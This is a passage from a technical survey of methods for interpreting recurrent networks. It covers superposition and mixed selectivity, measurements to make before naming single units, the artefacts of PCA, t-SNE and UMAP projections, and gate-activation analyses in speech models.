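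The incentive is also weak wherever the network behaves almost linearly. The hyperbolic tangent of 0.1 is 0.0997 and that of 0.3 is 0.291, so the function barely changes the values of units that stay near zero. Large parts of a trained gated network can behave this way. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* describes an LSTM trained to classify reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states across 1,000 reviews, and local linear approximations predicted each next state with little error. Although every unit had gates, the LSTM kept its running total of sentiment along a direction (a line attractor), much as the two-unit network keeps its sum.

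Training can also favour local codes by penalising the extra activity that mixtures require. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves, for a simple linear setting, that units become selective for single variables if activations can't be negative and the network minimises its total activity. Suppose $a$ and $b$ vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1. A unit that carries only $a$ must add a constant of 1 to avoid negative activations. The mixture $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ has the same variance but can fall as low as −1.41, so a unit that carries it must add 1.41. The mean squared activation is then 1.33 for the unit that carries only $a$ and 2.33 for the unit that carries the mixture.

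That advantage depends on which combinations of values occur. If $a$ and $b$ are never extreme together, so that $|a| + |b|$ never exceeds 1, the mixture never falls below −0.71 and becomes the more efficient option. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives the exact condition under which linear networks give the variables separate units, which is that their joint range is "sufficiently spread". The paper also confirmed the theory's predictions in nonlinear recurrent networks. But the hidden values of LSTMs and GRUs can be negative, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the networks in which people have found quotation and sentiment units.

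### More features than units

In the cases so far, some set of coordinates gives each variable its own unit. This is impossible when a network stores more features than it has units, a situation Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*.

The smallest example comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and has two features in one unit. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the unit's value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. The next layer can read feature 1 as $\max(0, h)$ and feature 2 as $\max(0, -h)$. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the unit is at zero, as if neither were there. The share of each feature's variance that this readout recovers is

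$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For features present 5% of the time, this is 0.947. The best linear readout gets 0.5, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore make a feature look half missing when the next layer can recover nearly all of it. In an activation plot, the unit would turn blue for one feature and red for an unrelated one.

Two units can represent three features in a similar way, with directions 120° apart. If only one feature is active, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and no readout can distinguish this state from one with no active features.

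Whether a network stores more features than it has units depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of differing importance through two units. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

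A unit that responds to several things isn't proof of superposition. In the earlier example of the subject's number and the open quotation, both units responded to both facts, but the facts lay along perpendicular directions, so a 45° rotation would give each its own unit. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds nonlinear codes as another possible explanation. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to the mixed units of a trained model. Superposition isn't inevitable, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes it to architectures that leave training free to pack features together.

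Recurrent networks have an extra source of crowding because they have to store the same feature from several time steps at once. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden units to repeat every input after a fixed delay. With a delay of three steps, the network must retain four inputs at once, the current one and the previous three.

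For example, a two-unit network could have recurrent weights that rotate its state by 90° at every step. An input of 1 sets the state to (1, 0), which then moves to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The readout $\max(0, -h_2)$ gives 0, 0, 0 and then 1, so the network correctly reproduces the input three steps later. A plot of unit 1 shows 1, 0, −1, 0, which looks like a response that disappears and then changes sign, even though the full state retains the input at every step.

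The trick depends on inputs being rare. If a second input of 1 arrives two steps after the first, the two cancel when the first is due. Old inputs also have to fade, or they would reappear in the output four steps later. The trained linear networks turned and shrank the state, so old inputs spiralled towards zero. When inputs were rare and the readout cut off negative values, inputs not yet due tended to stay on the side of the plane where the readout is zero. These arrangements aren't universal even in tiny networks. Shi and colleagues report that between 8% and 54% of the trained models had the geometries that the paper analysed, depending on how rare the inputs were.

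### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists found the same problem in brains. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied the prefrontal cortex, where single neurons respond to mixtures of task aspects. They argued that this *mixed selectivity* is useful if the mixing is nonlinear.

Suppose a brain or network represents two facts, $a$ and $b$, as +1 or −1, and has to respond when they match. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can do this. Adding units that carry $a+b$ and $a-b$ doesn't help, because a weighted sum of those is still a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. But a single unit that carries the product $ab$ is enough, since $ab$ is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Linear mixtures leave the four possible states in a plane, and adding the product moves them out of it. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the 2013 results,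 the recorded neurons spanned the largest number of dimensions the measure could give, after the researchers had enlarged the population by resampling. A simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same noise spanned fewer.

Nonlinear mixing makes units hard to name. A unit might have the value $a + ab$, where $a$ is the subject's grammatical number and $b$ is +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside. This unit equals $2a$ inside quotations and zero elsewhere, so someone who tested it only on quoted text would call it a number unit.

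Trained recurrent networks have many mixed units. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* examined a network that received a rule cue indicating whether colour or motion mattered, then a coloured moving stimulus. About 21.6% of its units responded to both the rule and the stimulus. The study counted any difference in response as selectivity, so this figure doesn't distinguish useful nonlinear mixtures from mere rotations.

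There is some disagreement about how much mixing helps. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes are more reliable in general, even when the task doesn't need the combinations. However, Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma in which averaging two stimuli within neurons made each one harder to recover, and did more harm than halving the neurons' gain. The two results are compatible, because a code that makes combinations easy to classify can make the individual items hard to recover, and a short-term memory for several items has to recover them individually.

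### Holding several items at once

Distributed codes can become ambiguous when a network adds several patterns together in the same units. Suppose four items have these codes in four units: A is (1, 1, 0, 0), B is (0, 0, 1, 1), C is (1, 0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 1, 0, 1). A and B add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do C and D. With one unit per item, the two sums would differ. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe.

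Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, argue that it pushes recurrent networks towards local codes. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on three-letter words. Each position had ten options, giving 1,000 possible words, of which either 30 or 300 were used for training. (Some of the "letters" were vowel pairs such as "ea".) The network received either one word at a time or a list of up to nine, and had to repeat the words in order.

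They measured a unit's selectivity for a letter strictly, as its lowest activation for any word with that letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. If the score is positive, a threshold on the unit's activation separates the two groups perfectly.

| Training | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100% | 0 |
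| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | very poor | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | close to familiar words | 14 |

In the last condition, 33 units had a selectivity above 0.1, and together they covered 23 of the 30 letters. Five repetitions of the simulations gave the same pattern. Bowers and colleagues suggest that with 30 words the network could resolve ambiguous sums by guessing the most likely familiar words, although this does not help with new words. They suggest that with 300 words there were too many candidates to guess from, so the network developed letter units.

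They also tested whether selective units might be a by-product of long or difficult training. They cut the hidden layer to as few as ten units and trained the network on single words for up to ten million trials, and no unit passed 0.5. The same team's earlier paper, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), found that the number of local codes grew with the number of items the network had to combine.

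This is good evidence that the task can create selective units, but the units explain less of the network's behaviour than one might expect. Four of the 33 were *less* active for their letter. Removing any one of the other 29 barely affected words without its letter, but caused failures on an average of 25% of the words with it. The effect varied widely, even between the two units selective for "i". Removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 caused failures on every word containing "i", while removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect. Redundancy could explain this, but removing the only unit selective for "x", which had a selectivity of 0.86, also had no effect.

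Going by the paper's individual figures, removing one of the 14 most selective units caused failures on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective units. The sample is small, but the result agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found in image classifiers. Even in the condition that most favoured local codes, the network must have stored part of its letter information elsewhere.

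Every network in the 2015 paper that developed letter units had a separate input unit and output unit for each letter, so its inputs and outputs already used a local code. The paper didn't test whether a large vocabulary produces selective units when the inputs are distributed too. Bowers and colleagues don't claim that distributed codes can never work, and they point to models that avoid the problem by activating one item at a time.

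Their findings fit well with those of Elhage and colleagues, despite the opposite emphasis. Features can share units with little error if they are rarely active together. If a task often requires them at the same time, sharing causes more errors, and separate units or directions become worth having. One can count how often two features are active together in the training data before looking at any unit.

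### Measurements to make before reading a single unit

Whether a particular unit deserves its own interpretation is therefore a question for measurement. These five tests bear on it directly:

| Measurement | A single-unit reading is justified if | It is not justified if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new text of the best unit and of a probe on all units | they are about equal | the probe is clearly better |
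| Best unit's score before and after a random rotation of the state | rotation lowers it sharply | rotation makes little difference |
| Share of its value that the unit keeps per step while the other units stay fixed | it is high enough for the value to last as long as needed | the value fades or changes without the others |
| The unit's value for the same stored content at different ages | it stays the same | it drifts or changes sign |
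| Weight on the product when features $a$ and $b$ and their product $ab$ predict the unit | it is near zero | it is large |

Researchers can use the rotation test to check whether the network's own axes are special. Suppose a feature lies entirely on one of 512 units, and the units are independent and vary equally. After a random rotation, the best of the 512 new coordinates would have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the feature. If the best new coordinate instead correlates with the feature nearly as strongly as the best original unit does, the feature isn't tied to a unit. As with probe weights, researchers should first rescale the units to equal variance.

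Measuring how much of a value a unit keeps on its own shows whether the unit stores the value or only helps to store it. Ablation alone couldn't show this in the two-unit network, where each unit keeps 75% per step and the sum keeps 100%. An LSTM cell keeps its value on its own when its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0. Most path channels in the Sokoban network probably wouldn't, because their contents depend on the recurrent weights.

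When the tests disagree, the claim has to be narrower. For example, the sentiment unit indicates a film review's sentiment fairly well, but the network also stores that sentiment elsewhere.

If the best unit and the linear probe both do badly, the network may still represent the feature. A small nonlinear probe should come next, because when two rare features share one unit, any linear readout can explain at most half of the variance. This probe needs the same controls as a unit search, since a more flexible probe can also memorise more easily.

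## Projecting hidden states onto two dimensions

If a network's computation is spread over many units, it makes sense to plot the whole hidden state. A state with 512 units is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each new word moves the point. A projection draws these points in a plane, usually so that similar states lie close together. This avoids having to pick a unit, but most of the differences between states disappear, and the projection method determines which ones.

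### Elman's trees and trajectories

Such pictures predate the LSTM. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, grouped the hidden states of a small simple recurrent network trained on strings from an artificial grammar. The states encoded information about the whole path through the grammar that led to them.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from a vocabulary of 29. Each word had its own input unit, so the input did not indicate which words were nouns. After training, Elman ran the text through the network again, averaged the hidden states for each word and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest items or groups into a larger group. The resulting tree split verbs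 from nouns, then animate from inanimate nouns, and then humans from animals. It also divided verbs by whether they take an object.

In a footnote, Elman relays Tony Plate's warning that a hidden state also reflects the preceding words. Words of the same category follow similar words, so their average hidden states would be similar even if the network had learned nothing. As a check, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual states and got the same tree, with no state in another word's branch. This shows that the averages did not hide overlap between the states of different words. Showing that training produced the categories would also require the same analysis of an untrained network.

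Another of Elman's experiments strengthens Plate's concern. Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Training had never activated the input unit for "zog", so the weights from that unit presumably still had their random starting values. The position of "zog" in the tree must therefore have come almost entirely from its context.

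A tree also loses the order of the states, as Elman pointed out. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the states vary most. The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items, and its sentences could contain relative clauses within relative clauses. Elman plotted how the state moved along selected components, which are numbered from the largest variance to the smallest:

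| Components | What they separated |
|---|---|
| 2 | singular and plural subjects of the main clause |
| 1 and 3 | subject and object nouns, and verbs that require, allow or exclude an object |
| 4 | nouns and verbs |
| 1 and 11 | main clauses and successive levels of relative clause |

The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" separated along component 2 at the first noun, stayed apart through the relative clause and merged after the main verb. This is good evidence of what sets the stored value and how long it lasts, but weaker evidence that the network uses component 2 to choose the verb.

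The network's hidden states also differed between successive relative clauses in sentences where the difference could not help predict the next word. A clear pattern in a projection can therefore reflect information that does not help with the task.

The level of embedding would have been easy to miss because it involved the eleventh component. But seventy components give 2,415 possible planes, so choosing one by eye is a search and needs the same controls as a search for a unit. Elman reports that the pattern for embedding held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes a chance finding unlikely.

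### How PCA chooses a plane

PCA starts with $N$ recorded states, subtracts their average $\bar h$ and computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(h_t-\bar h)(h_t-\bar h)^\top$$

The first component is the direction $v_1$, of length 1, that maximises the variance $v^\top C v$. Each later component has the largest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The solutions satisfy $Cv_k = \lambda_k v_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. A state's coordinate on that component is

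$$z_{t,k} = v_k\cdot(h_t-\bar h)$$

and the component's share of the total variance is $\lambda_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\lambda$s. The plane of the first two components is also the one that minimises the total squared distance from the states to the plane.

A two-dimensional PCA plot can understate the distance between two hidden states but never overstate it. The squared distance in the full space equals the squared distance in the plot plus the squared distance perpendicular to the plane, so points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

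PCA is sensitive to the scale of the units, which matters when projecting cell states. Suppose one LSTM cell counts evenly from 0 to 50 and 511 others each have a variance of 0.2. The counter's variance is about 208, and the others' variances total about 102. If the units are uncorrelated, the first component is the counter, with 67% of the variance. Rescaling every unit to equal variance prevents this, but it also amplifies the variation of units that barely change.

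The order of the steps does not affect the directions PCA finds, because $C$ is a sum. Any lines joining consecutive states are added after the states are plotted. Once PCA has found the directions, they stay fixed, so one can fit the plane on one set of texts and draw the paths of other texts in it.

### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange neighbours

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, has no fixed directions. It moves points around in the plane until the same pairs are neighbours there as in the full space. The version below follows Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

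For each state $h_i$, the method first turns distances into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ for each state so that the entropy of these probabilities equals $\log_2$ of the *perplexity*. The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state has. Averaging the two directions and dividing by $N$ gives each pair a single value, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2N$.

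In the plane, where state $i$ has the position $y_i$, the corresponding value is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm then shifts the points by gradient descent to reduce

$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost depends mostly on close neighbours. A pair with $p=0.01$ placed so far apart that $q=0.0001$ adds 0.046 to the sum, while a pair with $p=0.0001$ placed so close that $q=0.01$ subtracts 0.0005. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and a larger $q$ for one pair leaves less for the others. Minimising the cost therefore keeps neighbours together but does little to place distant groups correctly in a t-SNE plot.

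UMAP, published by McInnes, Healy and Melville in 2018, works in a similar way to t-SNE. It links each state to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15, with weights that decrease with distance. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before computing the weights, so that neighbour gets the full weight of 1 however far away it is. UMAP then combines the two directions of each link and makes a rough initial layout. It repeatedly pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart, which reduces the mismatch (a cross-entropy) between the link weights and the closeness of points in the plane. A separate setting controls how tightly points may pack. Like t-SNE, UMAP preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances between groups.

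Neither method uses the order of the steps, but the order can still affect the picture. If a state changes slowly, its nearest neighbours are the states just before and after it in the same text. Each passage then appears as a separate string, which may hide what the passages have in common. This problem affects slow signals, including those in t-SNE traces of speech models. Recording only every tenth or twentieth state reduces it.

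### A small variance with a large effect

None of these methods takes the readout into account. PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can control the output. Suppose a state has three uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 0.5:

| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Share of variance | Readout weight | Typical effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
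| 1 | 10 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 20.0% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 20 | 10 |

A plot of the first two coordinates shows 99.8% of the hidden states' variance. It leaves out the third coordinate, which changes the output ten times as much as the first does and accounts for 98.8% of the output's variance.

A mismatch this large is probably rare, because common training methods penalise large weights. A network could store the same information with a smaller weight by making the third coordinate larger. Milder cases occur, such as Elman's eleventh component, if the network used it. The main PCA plane of a sentiment network can also miss how the network handles negation.

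The direction with the most variance may track the current word or the position in the text and have little to do with the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

### Smooth curves from random data

People are less suspicious of PCA than of newer methods such as t-SNE and UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in the fields it surveyed used PCA much more often than either, and that they often used projections in ways that could lead to spurious interpretations.

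The best-understood artefact of PCA is a smooth curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes an independent random step at each moment, $x_t = x_{t-1}+\xi_t$. When the space has many more dimensions than the path has steps, and the path is long, component $k$ holds a share of the variance equal to

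$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so a plane holds about 76% of the variance of pure noise. The path's coordinate on component $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$, the first two components trace a parabola. Other pairs trace loops and figures of eight. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

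For a random walk that ends where it started, the same kind of calculation gives a circle, with about 61% of the variance in its plane. This circle is even easier to mistake for meaningful structure, and PCA orbits in looped transformers could mislead in the same way.

Recurrent networks can produce paths like these. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk that decays, $x_t=(1-\alpha)x_{t-1}+\xi_t$. A group of LSTM cells that have forget gates fixed at 0.98 and add random values at each step follows this equation with $\alpha=0.02$. For roughly the first two dozen steps, it behaves much like the ordinary walk. A projection fitted to one short sentence could therefore show a smooth arc even if the network had learned nothing.

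The result applies to a single path, so fitting the plane on thousands of texts largely removes this artefact. Independent random paths go in different directions, so no single curve fits them all. Elman's plots are fairly safe from the artefact because he computed the components from the whole training set.

Pooling doesn't help if all the paths share a smooth time course. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that are smooth, or that are copies of one signal shifted in time, even if the signals contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023).

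The effect of time shifts has a short derivation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every unit responds to an event with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but unit $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$h_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

The population varies along two directions, one for the signal and one for its rate of change. A bell curve plotted against its derivative forms a closed loop. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated neurons whose identical bell-shaped responses occurred at random times, and produced a horseshoe-shaped curve.

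In brain recordings, some of these shifts arise because researchers combine neurons from different sessions. In a recurrent network, the delays between units are real, so the loop is a real property of the network's states. But a reader of the plot would probably infer that the network stores two quantities, when it may store only one.

An arc or a loop doesn't prove that the path is random, either. A network that really goes through several stages also moves smoothly, and its plot can look the same.

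### Clusters and gaps in t-SNE and UMAP

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson warned that the sizes of t-SNE clusters and the distances between them may mean nothing. With a low perplexity, even random noise can form clumps.

If two distant clusters have the same shape but one is ten times as wide, each state in the wider cluster gets a $\sigma_i$ ten times as large. This cancels the larger distances in the formula for $p_{j|i}$, so t-SNE draws both clusters at about the same size.

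Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot doesn't show how well separated the clusters are in the original data. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means almost none. They showed how to take any clustered dataset and construct another that has a score arbitrarily close to 0 but produces exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity.

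Adding a constant to all the squared distances does not change t-SNE's neighbour probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose a state has neighbours at distances of 1 and 2, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5% farther, but the probabilities are the same.

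This property can also help t-SNE find groups despite independent noise in hundreds of units, because such noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Earlier theorems also guarantee that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear in the plot. A cluster in a t-SNE plot is therefore a reasonable hint that some states are closer to one another than to the rest, but not evidence that the difference is large.

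t-SNE can also lose clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. Adding one point at the centre of all the data destroyed the pattern. In so many dimensions, the distance between two typical points is about 1.4 times their distance to the centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. An all-zero starting state might have a similar effect on hidden states that vary around zero, which is a good reason to leave starting states out.

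t-SNE can also fail to show how extreme a rare state is. Bergam and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far an outlier can lie from the other points in any finished t-SNE plot, however extreme it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 points from financial data, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent points with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. PCA is therefore the better choice for finding the one character that puts a network into an unusual state.

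In their experiments, UMAP had similar weaknesses. It produced nearly the same plot for a real dataset and for a copy with much weaker clusters, although the clusters' positions changed. A single central point disturbed UMAP's plot less than t-SNE's, but several such points could change the shape of the clusters considerably.

Better software won't eliminate the distortion that comes from drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, whereas a 512-dimensional space has room for 513. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

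### A projection built for training and time

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) presents MM-PHATE, a projection designed for recurrent networks, as a way to follow hidden units through both a sequence and training. Each dot represents one unit at one time step and one stage of training, rather than a whole hidden state as in the methods above.

Each dot's features are the unit's activations on a sample of inputs, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. MM-PHATE links units at the same step and training stage if they respond similarly to the inputs. It also links each unit to itself at other steps and stages, more strongly if its responses are similar.

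PHATE, an earlier method based on random walks, does the rest. It converts the links into probabilities of jumping from one dot to another, then calculates a walker's chances of being at each dot after several jumps. Two dots are close if walkers starting from them have similar chances of reaching every other dot. PHATE compares the logarithms of these chances, then arranges the dots in two or three dimensions to match the resulting distances as well as possible.

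Xie and colleagues tested MM-PHATE on simulated units driven by two-dimensional systems with known behaviour. One system had a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to a repeating cycle as a parameter changes, and the other had a pitchfork bifurcation, where one stable state splits into two. They report that the projections recovered the general progression of each system and kept the two kinds distinct, even after smooth distortions of the underlying space. This is a better test than most projections get, because the right answer was known. But it covers only two simple systems, and deciding whether a projection "qualitatively" recovers a progression can depend on judgement.

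In networks trained to classify neural recordings and human movements, the pictures indicated phases in which the units' responses spread out or became compressed. Measures of these changes agreed with the results of linear probes, the effects of removing time steps, and the amount of information the states held about the correct label. This agreement makes the phases credible, but someone interested only in what the states encode could use the probes directly.

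In these formulas, the strength of a link depends on how similar the responses are, not on whether one step directly follows the other, so shuffling the steps would give the same picture with different time labels. Rescaling makes a unit that varies by 0.01 look as important as one that varies by 1. The graph also gets large quickly. A network with 128 units, recorded at 30 steps and 20 stages of training, has 76,800 dots and about 28 million possible links.

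### Checks for a projection

A PCA plot should first report the share of variance that the plane captures, ideally measured on texts that were not used to fit the PCA. If the share is low, the plot leaves out most of the state's movement. A high share is only limited reassurance, because a random walk would give 76%. t-SNE and UMAP have no equivalent measure.

Next, the researcher should redraw the plot with several random seeds, settings and samples of text. For t-SNE, perplexities of 5, 30 and 100 are a reasonable start. Kobak and Linderman argued in 2021 that the starting positions are also critical for the large-scale arrangement in both t-SNE and UMAP. A group that appears in only one plot isn't worth interpreting.

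A pattern in a projection should be stable across runs, but stability is weak evidence that the pattern is real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that some datasets give different clusters and outliers from run to run, while others give extremely stable pictures that overfit noise. Repeating the projection on new samples of text is a stronger test than changing the random seed, because noise specific to one sample should not reappear in another.

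As in a search for units, the next step is to compare the result with that of an untrained network. If the untrained network's projection also separates nouns from verbs, the separation may come from the word order and the architecture.

To test whether a smooth curve in a PCA plot reflects organised dynamics, one can take the differences between consecutive states, shuffle them and add them up again from the same starting state. The new path has the same steps, start and end as the original. If its PCA plot shows much the same arc or loop, the shape is no evidence of organised dynamics. Shuffling the recorded states themselves doesn't test this, because the PCA plane stays the same and only the lines connecting the points change. Shuffling the words before they enter the network instead tests whether the pattern depends on word order.

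One measure of neighbour preservation is the share of each state's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its ten nearest in the picture. With 2,000 states, a random arrangement would preserve only 0.5%. Neighbours from the same passage are best excluded, because they are easy to preserve and raise the score. Even a perfect score would not expose the misleading datasets that Bergam and colleagues constructed, because these keep every point's neighbours in the same order. The silhouette score has to be computed on the full hidden states as well.

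The last check is how much of the readout lies outside the plane. Let $w$ be the difference between the readout weights for two words, such as "are" and "is". Because PCA components are uncorrelated, the variance of the network's preference between the words splits exactly into

$$\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot h)=\sum_k (w\cdot v_k)^2\lambda_k$$

The share that the plot leaves out is the sum of the terms from $k=3$ onward divided by the sum of all the terms. This share is 98.8% in the three-coordinate example. t-SNE and UMAP don't allow this split, but colouring each point by its value of $w\cdot h$ shows whether nearby points lead to the same prediction.

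This formula covers only the current output, not what a direction does later through the recurrent weights.

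## Activation plots and projections in speech models

Activation plots and projections are harder to interpret for speech models than for text models. Researchers can compare a text model's activations directly with the characters or words it processes. A speech model instead receives a vector of acoustic measurements, called a frame, about every 10 milliseconds. These frames don't come with labels, so researchers usually add them by forced alignment, in which software matches a transcript to the recording and estimates where each phoneme (a speech sound such as /b/) starts and ends. Neighbouring sounds overlap, so even a careful boundary may be off by a frame or two.

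Speech models also need many more steps than text models to cover a word. *EARSHOT* (Magnuson, You and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of single words that averaged 659 milliseconds and 5.5 phonemes, with about 12 frames per phoneme. An LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.98 loses half of its value in 34 steps, which cover about six words of text but only half of a spoken word.

Neighbouring frames of speech are similar whatever the network does. The mouth and tongue move slowly compared with the frame rate, and a typical frame covers 20 milliseconds of audio, half of which it shares with the next frame. Even a network with no memory would therefore produce fairly smooth activation curves. The overlap and slow movement also mean that 1,000 frames provide fewer than 1,000 independent samples, since they cover only ten seconds of speech and perhaps 80 phonemes. If a unit seems to follow an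 acoustic feature, one can repeatedly shift its curve along the recording by a random few seconds and recompute the correlation each time. The results show how well equally smooth but unrelated curves match by chance.

### Gates at phoneme boundaries

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, trained a network with 256 LSTM units to turn a description of a sentence into a set of acoustic measurements for each 5-millisecond frame. They plotted the average of the 256 forget gates at each frame, with the phoneme boundaries marked. The average peaked at the boundaries and fell roughly linearly within each phoneme.

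As Wu and King point out, the network's inputs already contained the phoneme boundaries, so we can't conclude that it discovered phonemes. The 601 input features included the identities of the current phoneme and its neighbours, and the frame's position within the phoneme. Many of these features jump at a boundary, and a gate that followed the position feature would produce the linear fall.

The plot is also easy to misread, because a peak in the forget gate means that the average unit retained *more* at the boundaries. The average doesn't show how many units were involved. A rise of 0.1 could mean that all 256 gates opened slightly or that about 26 of them went from fully shut to fully open.

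Wu and King then searched for the cell that best matched the first mel-cepstral coefficient, one of 60 numbers the network had to produce to describe the spectrum. The best match, cell 120, had a correlation of 0.9. This is unlikely to be chance, because even if a recording contained only 40 independent values of the coefficient, the best of 256 unrelated cells would have an expected correlation of just under 0.5. The meaning of the match is less clear. Because the network had to output this coefficient, some direction in the hidden state has to follow it, and cell 120 may contribute a lot to that direction or hardly anything. Fixing the cell's activation and measuring the change in the output would show how much the cell matters.

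Wu and King's strongest evidence comes from removing whole components and having 30 listeners compare the resulting speech. Without the forget gate, so that cells always kept their full old value, listeners preferred the ordinary LSTM in 74.3% of comparisons and the altered one in 20.3%. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the peepholes (direct connections from cells to gates) made no significant difference. A simplified LSTM with only a forget gate had half as many recurrent-layer parameters and was preferred about as often as the full LSTM (45.3% against 46.5%). Wu and King conclude that this simplified LSTM is as good as any of the other systems, but listeners significantly preferred the version that lacked only peepholes, by 51.7% to 40.5%.

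These results show that the synthesiser needs a way to discard old values, but not that it needs the peaks at phoneme boundaries. To test this, one could keep the forget gates but replace their values near boundaries with typical values from the middle of a phoneme.

Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, predicted phoneme boundaries from the gate activations of networks that never received those boundaries as input. They trained small networks, with 32 recurrent units in the encoder, to reproduce the acoustic features of recordings from TIMIT, a speech collection with marked phoneme boundaries. They then averaged the activations of each type of gate over its units and predicted a boundary wherever the average rose especially sharply from one frame to the next. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of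 a marked boundary.

This tolerance makes the choice of score important. Predicting a boundary every 40 milliseconds finds 99.99% of the real ones and gets an F1 score of 71.07, where F1 is a common measure that combines precision and recall. Wang and colleagues therefore used the R-value, which penalises extra boundaries and gives the same predictions only 30.53. A perfect score on either measure is 100.

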